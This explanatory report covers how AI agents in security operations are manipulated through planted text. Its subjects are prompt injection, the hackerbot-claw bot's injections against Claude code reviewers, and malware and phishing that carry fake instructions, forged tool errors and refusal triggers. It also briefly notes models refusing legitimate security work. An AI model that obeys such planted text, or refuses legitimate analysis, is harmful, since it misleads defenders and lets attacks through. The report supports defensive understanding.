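# How opposing AI agents in security operations try to manipulate one another

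## How text written by one side's agent reaches the other's

Organisations use AI agents to defend their computer networks, and intruders use agents too. An agent here is a language model that uses tools in a loop to pursue a goal. For example, it might open a file, read the contents and choose what to look at next. A defender's agent reads the files, log entries and emails that an intruder left behind, while an intruder's agent reads whatever it finds on the machines it has entered. Each side can therefore write text for the other's agent to read, and some people have begun to do so.

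### Who runs agents, and for what

Most of the defending happens in a security operations centre (SOC), the team and systems that watch an organisation's networks and respond to attacks. A SOC works from telemetry, the logs and alerts that systems record about activity on them. *The Augmented Analyst* (Hubbard, 2026) divides the work of any SOC into collection, detection, triage, investigation and response. Many alerts are false alarms, so triage means deciding which ones to investigate.

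Agents now do some of that deciding. *Detecting and containing AI-powered threats with Google Security Operations agents* (Ramsey and Chakravarty, 2026) reports that Google's triage agent had investigated more than five million alerts by June 2026, and that it does in a minute what typically takes an analyst half an hour. These are Google's figures for its own product. The agent gathers evidence and gives a verdict with an explanation. Google's automatic containment tools were still in preview then, and human analysts kept control of the high-impact actions.

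Other agents examine artifacts, which are objects that come up in security work, such as files, log entries, emails and secrets. Hubbard describes phishing triage in which one agent reads the wording of a suspicious email while others check its attachments and links. Project Ire, the subject of Microsoft's *Ire identifies another LOTUSLITE specimen* (2026), uses tools to turn a suspicious program back into roughly readable code, then decides without an analyst whether the program is malicious or benign. Agents also review code by reading and commenting on pull requests, which are changes that outsiders propose to a software project. In 2026, the bot hackerbot-claw tried to interfere with this kind of review. The term "defender agent" covers all of these agents.

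It is harder to say how many SOCs depend on such agents. The SANS Institute's *2026 SANS SOC Survey Insights* (2026), based on answers from 444 practitioners about their workplaces, reports that about 79% of SOCs used AI or machine-learning tools, but only 36% had built them into a defined workflow. Such tools include much software that is not an agent, so the share of SOCs with a defender agent is presumably lower.

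The best current guide to the attacking side is *Familiar weaknesses, exploited faster*, published by the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) on 24 November 2026. *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) summarises its main points. The NCSC had seen "a marked rise" in attacks using AI since September, and organisations in several sectors had reported incidents. The attackers were using "agentic offensive frameworks", software intended for red teams, which organisations hire to test their defences by attacking them. They ran these frameworks with cheap open models or with illegally resold access to commercial ones. Most of the attention was on one framework, Artex, which was reportedly used to compromise the European Commission in October. The FBI had warned that both criminals and state-sponsored groups were using it.

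None of this relied on new weaknesses. The NCSC credited these attacker agents (agents that carry out some or all of an intrusion) with speed, exhaustive searching, quick learning from failure and low cost. They were also noisy, and so easy to detect, though the agency warned that future frameworks might be stealthier. The NCSC's *One does not simply defend agentically* starts from the premise that defenders can't use AI in the same way attackers can, and Martin relates that an NCSC technology chief has said autonomous defence is not yet mature enough to rely on. One reason is probably that an attacker agent that misreads a server wastes only a few minutes, while a defender agent that makes the same mistake may shut down a hospital's booking system.

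### Why a model can mistake evidence for orders

A language model acts on files and networks through ordinary software called the harness, which feeds it text and carries out its tool calls. When an analyst asks a defender agent about an alert, the harness combines the developer's standing instructions, the analyst's request and the material to examine, in that order, into one long text. The model then predicts one token (a word or a piece of one) at a time until it has produced an answer or a tool call. If it produces a tool call, the harness runs it and adds the result to the same text. The contents of an intruder's file thus end up in the same text as the developer's instructions, a few lines below them.

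Developers label which parts of a model's input are instructions and train the model to give those parts priority, but nothing in the model enforces the labels. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* (December 2025), David C, a technical director at the NCSC who publishes without a surname, compares this with how databases handle commands. In an SQL injection attack, someone types a database command into a web form that expects, say, a name, and the database runs it. Programmers solved this with parameterised queries, which send the name separately from the command so that the database can never interpret it as one. A language model can't separate instructions from data this way, because all it does is predict the next token. Detection tools, training and labels try to add the distinction, but David C thinks it quite possible that nobody will ever eliminate the vulnerability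 completely.

Willison (2022) proposed the term "prompt injection" in *Prompt injection attacks against GPT-3*, a day after Riley Goodside had posted some examples. Goodside had asked OpenAI's GPT-3 to translate into French a passage that contained an instruction, and the model followed the instruction instead of translating it. Adding a warning that the passage might contain tricks did not help. Willison wanted a version of GPT-3 that would take instructions and data through separate inputs, as databases can. A reader pointed out that one OpenAI model already did this, but injected text still worked on it. By April 2023, Willison had added a note calling the idea extremely difficult, if not impossible, on the existing architecture.

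In Goodside's examples, the person at the keyboard supplied the hostile text. *Not what you've signed up for* (Greshake, Endres and colleagues, 2023) describes an attacker who never talks to the model. The attacker places instructions in material that someone else's model is likely to read while working, such as a web page, an email or a shared code library, so that the model follows them instead of its user. The paper calls this indirect prompt injection and reports working demonstrations against Microsoft's Bing Chat, code-completion tools and test applications built by the researchers. In David C's example, a recruiter asks a model to score CVs, and one candidate has slipped an order to the model into their CV.

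Greshake and colleagues were already considering security work. Their list of ways to deliver planted text included emails that an automated spam detector would process, and they named Microsoft's Security Copilot among the products then arriving.

How much an injection can do depends on what the harness will carry out. If the model can only write summaries, an injection can only corrupt a summary. David C advises designers to assume that an injection into a model with tools could do as much damage as an attacker with direct access to those tools. Much of the later work on defences therefore tries to prevent the component that reads hostile text from taking actions, a design called privilege separation.

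### When the hostile text is the evidence

An office assistant that summarises web pages can skip any page that looks like a trap. This defence is crude, but the user loses only one source. A SOC can't do the same, because its job is to examine suspicious items.

*Poisoning the Watchtower* (Pandey and Bhujang, 2026) examines the case of logs. A server records the requests it receives, and each record includes some text written by the sender. An attacker with no password and no access to the network can therefore write into the victim's logs just by attacking. Delivery takes no extra work, because the request that carries the attack can also carry the text meant for the model. If the SOC deletes the sender's text from the record, it may also delete signs of the attack. It would also lose the attempted manipulation, which is fairly strong evidence that the sender was malicious.

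Search makes a defender's model more likely to read what an attacker wrote, and better search increases that risk. Many AI tools for SOCs do not read every log; they retrieve the entries most relevant to the analyst's question. *The blind sentinel*, an Emerging Evaluations Project paper on a test of one such tool, notes that when an analyst asks about suspicious activity, the attacker's own entries are often among the most relevant.

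Attacker-authored content is any text or data an opponent could have written or shaped, wherever it is stored. A log entry can qualify even though it sits on the defender's own password-protected server and looks like an internal record. An agent that judged text by its most recent source would trust that entry.

Attacker agents are exposed in the same way. An agent exploring a stolen account reads file names, notes and credentials that the account's owner controls. Defenders have long left bait there, including canaries, which are decoy resources that raise an alarm when someone touches them. Canaries were catching human intruders well before attackers used AI agents. Planting text to influence the intruder's model is a newer idea.

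### Making the reader obey, believe or stop

One side's agent can plant text to make the other side's agent obey an order, believe something false, or stop working. ("Obey" and "believe" here describe only the agent's behavior.) All three aims have precedents in the threats that Greshake and colleagues listed in 2023, which include remote control of the model, manipulated content and denial of service.

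*The blind sentinel* describes a log tool that obeyed an instruction planted in its evidence. The study put the instruction in a simulated log and asked the tool for a summary of security anomalies. In 362 of 2,250 runs (16.1%), the model treated the log text as a command from its operator, and its summary told the analyst to report the incident to an address belonging to the attacker.

False evidence leads the agent that reads it to a wrong conclusion without giving it instructions. A possible case appeared in a malicious program that Microsoft gave to Project Ire in May 2026. The program contained, in plain text, a boast naming a known hacking group as its author. Microsoft noted that the boast might be a developer's leftover, a trophy or a deliberate plant, and that such a string could bias an AI analyst's verdict. Ire made no claim about authorship and based its verdict of "malicious"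 on what the code did. The program also contained a function whose name, perhaps by accident, was misleading. The name suggested that the function worked deep in the operating system's network software, but it only arranged for the program to start at login. A less careful agent would have believed the name, and defenders would then have written detection rules for behaviour that might not exist.

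An attacker can also try to make a defender agent stop its analysis by planting a refusal trigger in a malicious file. A refusal trigger is a passage, unrelated to what the file does, about a subject that the model's developer has trained it to refuse. If the passage triggers the model's safety training, the agent declines to continue and the file goes unexamined. This can happen even if the model believes nothing false about the file and follows no instructions in it.

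These aims describe how the text acts on the model, and an attacker may not care which one succeeds. An intruder who wants an alert to disappear could order the agent to close it, supply a false innocent explanation, or get the agent to give up. The difference matters to the defender because a filter that looks for commands will miss a misleading function name.

Planted text persuades an AI, in the ordinary sense of the word, when it gives the model something to weigh, such as a reason, a piece of evidence or a claim to authority. When Pandey and Bhujang tested malicious log entries containing false claims of authority, OpenAI's gpt-4o-mini, with no defences in place, labelled 68% of them as benign. They think the claim changed how the model weighed the rest of the entry, which would resemble persuasion, but they measured only the labels, which can't show why the model chose them. A tired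 human analyst might also believe such a claim. They also tested text that imitated the formatting of trusted output, which misled the model in 96% of its summaries, again without defences. "Persuasion" describes this only loosely, because formatting makes no claim that could convince anyone. A rough test for persuasion is whether the text might also fool a competent person who read it. False evidence often would, but forged formatting and text meant to trigger a model's refusal mostly would not.

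### Attempts, demonstrations and harm

Evidence on this subject comes in three kinds, and reports of it often run them together.

The first is the attempt found in the wild, in which someone wrote text apparently meant for an opponent's agent. One example is the macOS.Gaslight malware, which was written to mislead AI analysts. Such a find shows that someone thought the trick worth trying, but not whether any agent fell for it. In some cases, such as the boast in Microsoft's sample, it is unclear whether there was a trick at all.

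Laboratory demonstrations test whether a particular model in a particular set-up can be manipulated, and their success rates are a poor guide to other models and set-ups. The 16.1% in *The blind sentinel* is an average over five small open models, whose individual averages ran from 2.4% to 26.4%, and over nine conditions, some of which produced no successes. In two of those, the search step never showed the model the planted text, so the zero is not evidence of resistance. The investigators also warn that a model with a low score may just be bad at following instructions of any kind. Pandey and Bhujang tested only gpt-4o-mini, a 2024 model that is old by this field's standards, on synthetic logs. Newer models may do better. However, neither team let its attacker see the results and try again, and an adaptive attack, revised in response to the particular defence it faces, could do better than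 any fixed text.

Confirmed harm is the hardest to establish. Someone has to show that an agent in real use read the text, that the text changed what the agent did, and that a loss followed. The rise that the NCSC reported in November 2026 does not settle this, because it concerns intrusions that agents carried out, and a defender whose agent was fooled during one would not necessarily know. Confirming harm requires records like those David C recommends keeping, which include the model's full input and output and every tool call. Without them, it is hard to tell whether an agent closed an alert because of planted text or by mistake. The attacker might know which it was, but has little reason to publish that.

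## An AI bot tries to manipulate AI code reviewers, 2026

In late February 2026, a new account called hackerbot-claw began attacking well-known projects on GitHub, a site where developers store and share code. Most of the attacks exploited ordinary software flaws, but a few contained text addressed to AI agents that the projects used to review code or sort bug reports. The account's profile described its owner as an AI agent, which makes this the clearest public case of one side's AI agent writing to the other side's.

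All of the attacks went through GitHub Actions, which runs a project's routine jobs automatically. These jobs, called workflows, are scripts that start on events such as a stranger opening a pull request. This is usually safe because a workflow started by an outsider's request has few privileges, but one setting gives it the project's own permissions and passwords. If a workflow with that setting also fetches and runs the stranger's version of the code, the stranger can do whatever the project's own automation can do.

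### Who was behind the account

Sharma's *hackerbot-claw* (2026), written for the security company StepSecurity, was the first detailed investigation published. The bot's account was created on 20 February. On its profile, the bot called itself an "autonomous security research agent powered by claude-opus-4-5" (Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5), asked for cryptocurrency donations and advertised an index of 47 vulnerability patterns. The evidence that it used Opus 4.5 is this self-description. SC Media's *AI bot facilitates sweeping GitHub repository compromise* relays a claim that the bot had scanned about 47,391 repositories. Boost Security's *MegaGame10418* identifies the software as the AI agent OpenClaw.

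Investigators disagree about how much the model did alone. Sharma calls the bot autonomous, as does Genkin (2026) in *hackerbot-claw Operation Review*. *Hackerbot-Claw* (Cohen, 2026), written for Pillar Security, examines the question most closely. In one case, the account pushed its first change only 11 seconds after copying a repository. A person couldn't type that fast, but an ordinary script with the changes prepared in advance could do it.

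Other traces suggest that a person was involved. Somebody started ten of the 69 runs of the profile's automated jobs by hand, in four sessions at times that would suit someone living in the Americas. Shortly after the Trivy attack, the account also cut its public profile updates from every half hour to every five hours, which looks like an attempt to attract less attention. Cohen concludes that a human chose the targets and the strategy and used a language model as an "execution layer" that wrote the attacks and opened the pull requests. The same article's opening summary calls autonomous operation highly likely, but it also describes a human strategist in charge. A human directing a model seems the best reading of the evidence, though it leaves open which of them wrote the text aimed at other agents.

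### How many projects it compromised

Published counts of the bot's successful attacks differ. Sharma's article alone gives three: the bot ran code in "at least 4 out of 7" targets, then in at least six, and finally compromised five of seven. InfoQ's *AI-Powered Bot Compromises GitHub Actions Workflows Across Microsoft, DataDog, and CNCF Projects* also gives five of seven. SC Media repeats a figure of at least half a dozen compromised projects, but the list includes Ambient Code, where the attack failed.

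Cohen is stricter and counts three confirmed cases out of six targets: the security scanner Trivy, a popular directory of Go software called awesome-go, and Akri, a cloud-computing project. He treats Microsoft and the monitoring company Datadog as unconfirmed. But Datadog's own investigators, Hamsen, Serrania and Tafani-Dereeper, report in *When an AI agent came knocking* that the bot ran code in their pipeline, which makes four well-supported cases. Microsoft is a likely fifth, because a step that should have taken milliseconds took more than two and a half minutes. At RustPython, a seventh target, the project's machine began to process a hidden command, but a decoding error stopped it.

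Counts of the targets also differ. Boost Security lists eight repositories. Hamsen and colleagues, who worked from the account's activity log, count nine, belonging to six organisations. Across those nine, they count 16 pull requests, two issues (bug reports or requests that anyone can file with a project) and eight comments.

### Two issues written for Datadog's triage agent

Datadog develops its main monitoring program in a public repository. When someone files an issue there, a workflow uses Claude to decide which team should handle it, and Claude's explanation goes into a message on the company's chat system. Hackerbot-claw filed issues containing instructions for Claude at about 07:28 and 07:42 UTC on 27 February.

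In one issue, the attacker asked Claude to put a hackerbot-claw label on every open issue. In the other, the attacker asked for an extra entry in the file that records who is responsible for which code, but the entry would have had no effect because the account it named did not exist. Both issues also included a request for a short story about hackerbot-claw. The text referred to some of the defensive instructions in Datadog's prompt, so the attacker evidently knew about them and was trying to get round them, which already made this a crude adaptive attack.

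The attack did not work. Claude identified the first issue as malicious and said that a proper triage would follow. In its response to the second, it mentioned an attempted injection, "which I ignored per instructions". The phrase "per instructions" suggests that Datadog's prompt helped stop the attack, along with whatever resistance Anthropic had trained into the model.

Hamsen and colleagues also concluded that if the orders had succeeded, even an attacker who could run code in that workflow could not have reached sensitive secrets, created pull requests or put code into the repository. They did not rule out lesser mischief, such as adding thousands of pointless labels or posting a strange story in a company chat channel.

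### A replaced instruction file at ambient-code

The second encounter came about 22 hours later, at 05:26 UTC on 28 February. The Datadog issues came earlier, although InfoQ calls this the first documented attack by one AI on another. The project ambient-code/platform used Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, running Claude Sonnet 4.6, to review each pull request automatically. Claude Code reads a file of project instructions when it starts work.

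Hackerbot-claw opened a pull request that replaced 109 lines of documentation in the project's instruction file with orders for the reviewer, Claude, to alter the project's front page, commit and push the change, and post a comment approving the pull request. The workflow was seriously flawed because it fetched the attacker's copy of the project and told Claude to read the instruction file from that copy. The model therefore received the attacker's text as the project's own rules, which made the text much better placed to influence the model than if it had been in the body of a bug report.

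Claude still refused. According to Sharma, Claude opened its review with a security warning and called the change a "textbook AI agent supply-chain attack via poisoned project-level instructions". It also pointed out that every later Claude Code session would load the bad file if the maintainers merged the change. According to Cohen, detection took 82 seconds.

Twelve minutes later, the bot opened a second pull request, this time disguising the orders as the project's review policy. Claude's reasoning is hidden in the main logs but visible in the job's summary. After reading the list of changes, Claude noted that the instruction file in its context was the malicious version from this pull request. It then posted a warning against merging, quoted the planted orders and listed the documentation the change would destroy. The review took 89 seconds and 14 tool calls, and cost $0.39. Claude recommended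 closing both pull requests and requiring a maintainer's approval for any future change to the instruction file.

The list of changes, which a reviewer has to read anyway, probably helped a lot because it showed that an unknown outsider had just written the "project rules". An agent that read the same file after a merge would not have had that clue in front of it.

The workflow allowed Claude to view pull requests, list issues and post comments, but not to write files or use git, the program that records changes to code. If Claude had believed the file, the vandalism and the unauthorised commit would therefore have failed, but it could have posted the false approval as a comment. A maintainer would still have had to merge the pull request, but the comment might have reassured them.

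Those limits mattered because the project had loosened almost every other restriction. The workflow ran with write permission and fetched outsiders' code. It also accepted requests from any GitHub user, and nobody had acted on a warning about this in its log. The maintainers later disabled the workflow.

### Most of the damage came from ordinary flaws

The bot attacked other projects without having to persuade an AI. At awesome-go, it changed a script that checked the quality of submissions, and the project's workflow ran the new version. Sharma counts six attempts over 18 hours, of which only the last two succeeded. The final one sent the attacker a token, a kind of temporary password, with permission to change the code. Cohen could not establish whether anyone used it before it expired. At Akri, the bot only had to add one line to a script.

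Trivy, a widely used vulnerability scanner from Aqua Security, suffered the most damage. One of its workflows ran outsiders' code with access to a token for the whole organisation. According to Sharma, hackerbot-claw's code ran there early on 28 February, and 19 minutes later the attacker used the stolen token to deface the project's front page. The attacker also made the repository private, deleted years of releases and published a malicious extension for a code editor. The extension launched up to five AI coding assistants on a developer's machine, with their permission checks turned off, and prompted them to collect credentials and send them out. Cohen reports no confirmed victims of the extension.

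It is less clear that the AI bot stole the token. Boost Security found that another account, MegaGame10418, had attacked the same workflow about five hours before the hackerbot-claw campaign began, and had most likely used a conventional script to take the token during that attack. A Trivy maintainer thought both accounts probably belonged to the same attacker. The maintainers' audit log, relayed in *Trivy wiped out after a supply chain attack by an AI bot*, on Stephane Robert's blog, shows misuse of the token starting at 12:01 UTC on 27 February. Hackerbot-claw opened its pull request about 15 hours later, and the releases disappeared only on 1 March. This conflicts with Cohen's version, in which the whole takeover lasted less than 45 minutes.

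The bot's operator did have the token, though. Boost Security's *20 Days Later* notes that on 28 February Aqua's service account created branches named with hackerbot-claw's trademark emoji. Aqua Security's *Ongoing Investigation and Continued Remediation* (2026) explains that the company replaced its credentials on 1 March but missed some, and on 19 March an attacker used the remaining access to publish a malicious version of Trivy. The malware carried the name of a known criminal group, TeamPCP. Aqua considers that attribution plausible but warns that the label could be false.

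### An AI detector caught the attack after the code had run

About two hours before it filed the issues at Datadog, hackerbot-claw attacked another of the company's repositories, datadog-iac-scanner. It hid a command in a file name. A workflow pasted the names of changed files into a script, which ran the command instead of treating it as a name, much as in SQL injection.

Datadog has an AI detector for malicious pull requests, called BewAIre. *Detecting malicious pull requests at scale with LLMs*, by Lamb, Hamsen and colleagues, describes the original version, in which a language model read the changes in each pull request, classified them as benign or malicious and wrote an explanation for the security team. In the later version, a cheap model screens every pull request and passes suspicious ones to a stronger model, which can use tools to look up the author's history, earlier commits and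 other context. *From single pull requests to full software packages*, by Doutre, Peronnet and colleagues, reports that this second stage raised accuracy on 690 test changes from 97.4% to 99.86%, mainly by cutting false alarms from 17 to none. The one remaining error must have been a missed attack. These are Datadog's results for its own product, on its own test set.

BewAIre easily recognised hackerbot-claw's pull request as malicious. The first stage decoded the hidden command, showing that it would download and run a program. The second stage added evidence about the author's account, which was seven days old and had no followers and an empty profile.

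According to the timeline in Hamsen and colleagues, BewAIre detected the attack but did not stop it. The bot opened the pull request at 05:26:25 UTC, and its command ran 17 seconds later but failed. BewAIre's alert arrived at 05:26:58, after the command had run. At 05:44:30 the bot opened a second pull request, and this time the command worked within 15 seconds. BewAIre flagged that one too, but it reports to people and does not stop workflows, and the flawed workflow was still active. Datadog merged a fix at 16:28, about eleven hours after the first alert.

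Ordinary permissions limited the damage, and they didn't depend on any human or AI recognising the attack. The workflow could write to the repository, and the attacker used that access to push a new branch with a harmless commit. But Datadog's organisation-wide rules required a pull request for any change to the main branch, restricted who could alter release tags, and prevented workflows from creating or approving pull requests. The workflow also had no critical secrets to steal.

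BewAIre's success is also weak evidence that it can resist manipulation, because the hostile text in those pull requests was written to run as a shell command, not to persuade a model. Datadog's testers have tried to fool BewAIre with injections and other deceptions. Lamb and colleagues say this helped them improve it, but they give no success rates. The two-stage design also adds a risk. If the cheap first-stage model judges a change benign, the stronger model never sees it, so Doutre and colleagues had to make the first stage especially sensitive to suspicious changes.

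### How much Claude's refusals prove

Sharma concludes that Claude's detection was "the only defense that held". Cohen claims more narrowly that it was the only control to stop an attack at the point of execution instead of afterwards. Both claims are overstated, because Datadog's branch rules held even after the attacker had code running inside the pipeline. Cohen also treats the Datadog issues as decoys used for reconnaissance, and so misses that Claude had refused orders there too.

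Claude refused even at ambient-code, where the attacker's text sat in the place meant for the project's rules. But the public record contains only four attempts, all against Claude. If such attempts worked half the time and were independent, there would still be a 1 in 16 chance that all four failed. Hamsen and colleagues warn that current models remain vulnerable, particularly when an attacker can keep trying.

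The attempts were also easy to spot. Requests to label every issue or write a story about the attacker have nothing to do with triage. Even the version disguised as policy demanded changes that no reviewer should make, and it came from an account whose name began with "hackerbot". The bot never tried false evidence on these agents, such as a plausible but false reason to think a dangerous change was safe. To resist that, Claude would have had to judge the facts correctly, which is harder than noticing an instruction from an outsider.

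Persistence may matter more than subtlety. At awesome-go the bot failed four times before it succeeded, but it gave up on each AI reader after two attempts. Its operator may have judged the readers too difficult or found easier targets. A careless workflow was clearly an easier target than Claude for this attacker on those days. A maintainer can permanently fix a careless workflow by changing a few lines, as Datadog did the same day, but David C warned that prompt injection may never have a complete fix.

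## Malware and email written to mislead AI analysts

Malware authors were writing to AI models more than a year before hackerbot-claw wrote to Claude. Analysts now routinely give suspicious files to a language model and ask what they do. A program can carry plenty of text that has no effect when it runs, such as programmers' comments or stored phrases that the code never uses. The model reads that text along with the rest of the file, so an author can write to the model without changing how the malware works.

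### Early samples told the model what to conclude

In early June 2025, someone in the Netherlands anonymously uploaded a program called Skynet to VirusTotal, a site that checks suspicious files with many antivirus scanners. The program collected information about the computer and set up a connection through the Tor anonymity network, but it looked unfinished because it printed the data on the screen instead of sending it anywhere. It also contained text telling any AI model that read it to forget its instructions and report that it had found no malware.

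Check Point Research's *In the Wild* (2025) presented this as the first attempt of its kind. The researchers showed the code to two OpenAI models, o3 and gpt-4.1. Both ignored the order and continued the analysis, and the researchers doubted that the trick had ever been close to working. They did not identify the code's author and could only guess at the motive, which may have been just curiosity. They tested only two models, and a weaker one might have obeyed.

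In *Ignore all instructions and read this blog*, a survey for Cisco's research group Talos, Fetterman (2026) traces the practice back to FRUITSHELL, a short script from January 2025 that gives an intruder remote control of a machine. A comment in the code falsely told AI readers that the script was harmless and only did some arithmetic. The comment is closer to false evidence than to an order, though it also suggested that analysis was unnecessary. Google's threat researchers have reported FRUITSHELL in real use.

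Over the next 15 months, Talos found the same comment, word for word, in nine other scripts that were not versions of FRUITSHELL and came from at least four sources. This copying is weak evidence that the comment worked, because pasting it in takes almost no effort and the malware runs just as well if no model ever reads it.

### The Hades packages added forbidden subjects

In June 2026, the security company Socket found malware called Hades in packages, the bundles of reusable code that developers download from public registries such as PyPI (for Python) and npm (for JavaScript). SC Media's *Mini Shai Hulud Hades variant affects 23 PyPI package versions* reports that Socket first found Hades in 19 PyPI packages, most of them for biology or AI, and a day later in 23 more package versions. SecurityWeek puts the total across both registries at 471 malicious artifacts. Hades ran when a developer's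 program loaded an infected package. It stole passwords and access tokens, then used them to publish infected versions of other packages.

The main malicious file opened with a long comment for AI readers. According to Socket's description, reproduced in Schneier on Security's *Embedding Forbidden Text in Spyware to Discourage AI Analysis* (2026), the comment combined fake system instructions with material about nuclear and biological weapons that models' safety policies forbid. Socket thought the comment could make a model refuse, lose track of its task or settle on a verdict before it reached the malware.

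StepSecurity, which investigated the same campaign, instead describes the text as an order to ignore the code and report the package as clean. The two accounts are compatible if this order was among the fake system instructions that Socket describes. In that case, the comment was meant both to make the model follow instructions and to make it stop.

The investigators also disagree about who wrote Hades. SC Media notes that it follows the pattern of malware by TeamPCP, the group whose name appeared on the malicious version of Trivy in March. StepSecurity attributes it to an actor it calls Miasma. These may be two names for the same people, but similarity to earlier malware is poor evidence of authorship here, because other people could have copied the code. Some Shai-Hulud code has leaked, according to SentinelLABS's *macOS.Gaslight*, a report on a different piece of malware. The leaked code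 contained a string meant to stop Claude Code from analysing it.

Neither Socket nor StepSecurity names a product that the comment fooled. Socket pointed out that conventional methods still worked, such as using rules to match known malicious code or monitor a program's behavior. It considered the comment a practical trick only against "naive LLM-first triage systems", which feed the beginning of a file to a model without marking it as untrusted.

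Hades also searched infected machines for the configuration and rule files of 14 AI coding tools and altered them so that the malware would start when a developer next used one of them. Hackerbot-claw had needed a pull request to tamper with a similar file at ambient-code, but Hades could edit the files directly because it was already on the developer's machine.

### macOS.Gaslight imitated the analyst's software

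An Apple security update in early June 2026 led researchers at SentinelLABS, part of the security company SentinelOne, to a Mac program uploaded to VirusTotal on 22 May. The program could copy browser data and the keychain, where macOS keeps passwords, and it let an operator run commands on the machine through Telegram. SentinelLABS attributes it with high confidence to a hacking group aligned with North Korea. The published evidence is largely that Apple's detection rules place the program in a malware family SentinelLABS had already linked to that country.

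SentinelLABS named the malware Gaslight because its 38 fake system messages seem designed to make an AI agent doubt its own session. The messages report that access has expired, memory or disk space has run out, and operations keep failing. Some warn of security problems in the analysis itself.

When a tool fails, the harness passes the model an error message. Gaslight's messages copied the layout harnesses use, so a model could mistake them for reports from its own tools. They gave false information about the state of the analysis rather than about the file, to make the agent stop early or refuse the work. Stopping is often the right response to a full disk, so an agent could be fooled while following its instructions perfectly. The harness can detect this deception more reliably than the model, since ordinary software can check whether the disk is full.

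SentinelLABS doesn't report testing the messages on a model or finding a product that stopped its analysis because of them. None of VirusTotal's static scanners flagged the file when the report came out, but those scanners don't read messages addressed to a language model, so their results can't be used to judge whether the trick works. The closest public measurement is probably Pandey and Bhujang's test of forged formatting in log entries.

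Talos has found imitation that is more closely tailored to the AI models reading it. Cadieux (2026), in *Making sure the checks get printed*, calls one technique "template spraying" and describes it as an attempt to trick specific models. Each family of models is trained to recognise its own markers, which show where one speaker's words end and another's begin. Copies of those markers in a file may make hostile text look like a new message from someone the model should trust. At least one malware family in the Talos survey, MANTLEMAZE, also abuses a flawed driver to switch off the victim's security software, which would help the attacker even if the text fooled no AI model.

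### GuardBreaker relied on the model's safety rules

At the end of August 2026, the security company ESET described a simpler trick, which it named GuardBreaker. A script used in the early stages of an attack on a target in Ukraine contained a comment asking for help with building a nuclear weapon. ESET concluded that the comment was meant to set off the safety rules of the analyst's model, so that the model would stop before it reached the malicious code. The comment made no claim about what the script did and, unlike the refusal trigger in Hades, came with no fake instructions.

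The attribution is stronger than for the earlier samples because the script was meant to install MATCHBOIL, a program that ESET has seen only the Russia-aligned group UAC-0099 use. Help Net Security's *Russian hackers plant nuclear weapon prompt in malware to trip AI safety* adds that the group usually attacks transport and energy organisations, and that it has passed victims on to Sandworm, a hacking unit of Russian military intelligence. ESET infers that the group thought the target's defences might include an AI system. The group had taken a similar precaution before, when it checked victims' machines for tools that human malware analysts use.

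Models refuse such requests because their developers want to keep dangerous knowledge from users. But the user here is the analyst, who asked only what the script does. A model that refuses has mistaken a sentence in the evidence for a request from the analyst, the same confusion of data with instructions that makes ordinary injections possible. Stricter rules may make a model easier to stop this way. Defenders have exploited the same weakness in attacker agents by planting passages called context bombs. Models also sometimes refuse legitimate security work when nobody has planted anything, as defenders found during the 2026 intrusion at Hugging Face.

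As with the earlier samples, there is no public evidence that GuardBreaker worked. BugsToday's *Russian Malware Is Trying to Attack Your AI Security Analyst* (2026) notes that nobody has named a model or security product that GuardBreaker got past.

Malware authors began with orders and false assurances, then imitated the analyst's software, and later exploited safety rules. They probably changed methods partly because developers have trained models to resist orders found in files. A fake disk error contains no order to resist, and a forbidden subject exploits a different part of the training. The older methods remain in use, though. Hades combined orders with forbidden subjects, and people were still copying FRUITSHELL's comment in 2026. ESET also cites another method, used in an npm package whose author repeated one phrase tens of thousands of times, apparently to fill a model's context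 window.

### Emails for two readers

A phishing email has to get past a security filter before it can deceive a person. *Gmail Hidden Prompts Suggest Attackers Attempt AI Prompt Injection in Email Phishing* (Apostol, 2025) describes an August 2025 campaign that sent Gmail users urgent warnings about an expiring password. The emails also contained text that may have been meant to manipulate automated security analysis. Apostol calls the injection only "possible", so the campaign is a weaker example than the malware, where the intended reader is obvious.

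A much larger campaign used false evidence instead of orders. *Technique developed to evade traditional spam filters seen in over a million* (2026), from the email security company Barracuda, describes retail-themed phishing emails with hidden text. According to Cyber Daily's *Barracuda warns of AI-era resurgence in ‘text salting’ phishing attacks* (2026), the senders add large amounts of harmless text that the recipient can't see but a scanner can, so most of what the scanner evaluates is innocent. Spammers were doing this long before language models existed. Barracuda says it also works on newer AI-based filters but doesn't give a success rate.

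In October 2026 Barracuda reported phishing emails that contained instructions for AI assistants. *Attackers Hide AI Prompt Injections Inside Phishing Emails* (Mascellino, 2026) describes one that looked like internal correspondence and came from a public-sector address, which helped it pass filters that judge senders by reputation. For the human reader, it had a password-protected attachment, which is hard for security software to inspect, and the password was in the message. If the recipient overlooked the email, hidden instructions could make their AI assistant describe it as legitimate or urgent. In another example, an invoice email instructed the assistant to include in its summary a fake task to change a supplier's bank details.

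These hidden orders were written for an office assistant rather than a defender agent, but phishing triage agents read the same emails. An assistant's summary can also undo the work of a filter by making the recipient trust a message they would have ignored. Barracuda did not say how widespread the campaign was or whether any assistant had followed the orders. Its advice includes removing hidden text before an AI reads the message and requiring a person to approve payments. A security tool could usefully keep a copy of the text it removes as evidence against the sender.

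### When a refusal counts as a clean result

The danger of a refusal depends on what the software around the model does next. Suppose a company checks every package that its developers download. A program sends each file to a model, asks for a one-word verdict, and blocks the package only if the answer is "malicious". If the model refuses, its reply contains no verdict, so the program lets the package through as if the model had found it clean. Engineers call this failing open. A crash, or an answer that breaks off halfway, has the same effect.

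Letting a package through after a failed scan is an easy mistake to make. Scanners also fail for innocent reasons, and a company that blocked the package every time would often delay its own developers. The programmer who allowed this may have been thinking of network faults, not of an attacker who can cause the failure on purpose.

ESET says that missing output must lead to further checks and that no single model should have sole authority to declare code safe. BugsToday likewise says that a refusal should trigger escalation. But if every refused file goes to a human analyst, attackers can fill the analyst's queue, and ESET warns that they could exploit the delays from human review. It therefore makes sense to try other automated checks first, such as a second model or a sandbox, an isolated machine on which the file can run while software records what it does. Older tools such as sandboxes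 have no safety rules for attackers to trigger, and Juraj Janosik, who heads ESET's AI work, told Help Net Security that some of them may be cheaper and more reliable than complex AI models.

The planted text can itself reveal the malware, since an installation script has no ordinary reason to discuss nuclear weapons. In *Introducing CAIRN*, Fetterman (2026) argues that text written for a model has to be readable, so defenders can always search for it. He describes a Talos tool that searches the text extracted from files, along with records of the files' behaviour, and has a filter for phrases addressed to AI analysts. An ordinary text search doesn't follow instructions, so the phrases it finds can't redirect it or make it stop. However, it will miss subtler deceptions, such as a misleading function name, and may flag legitimate software that contains instructions for its own AI.

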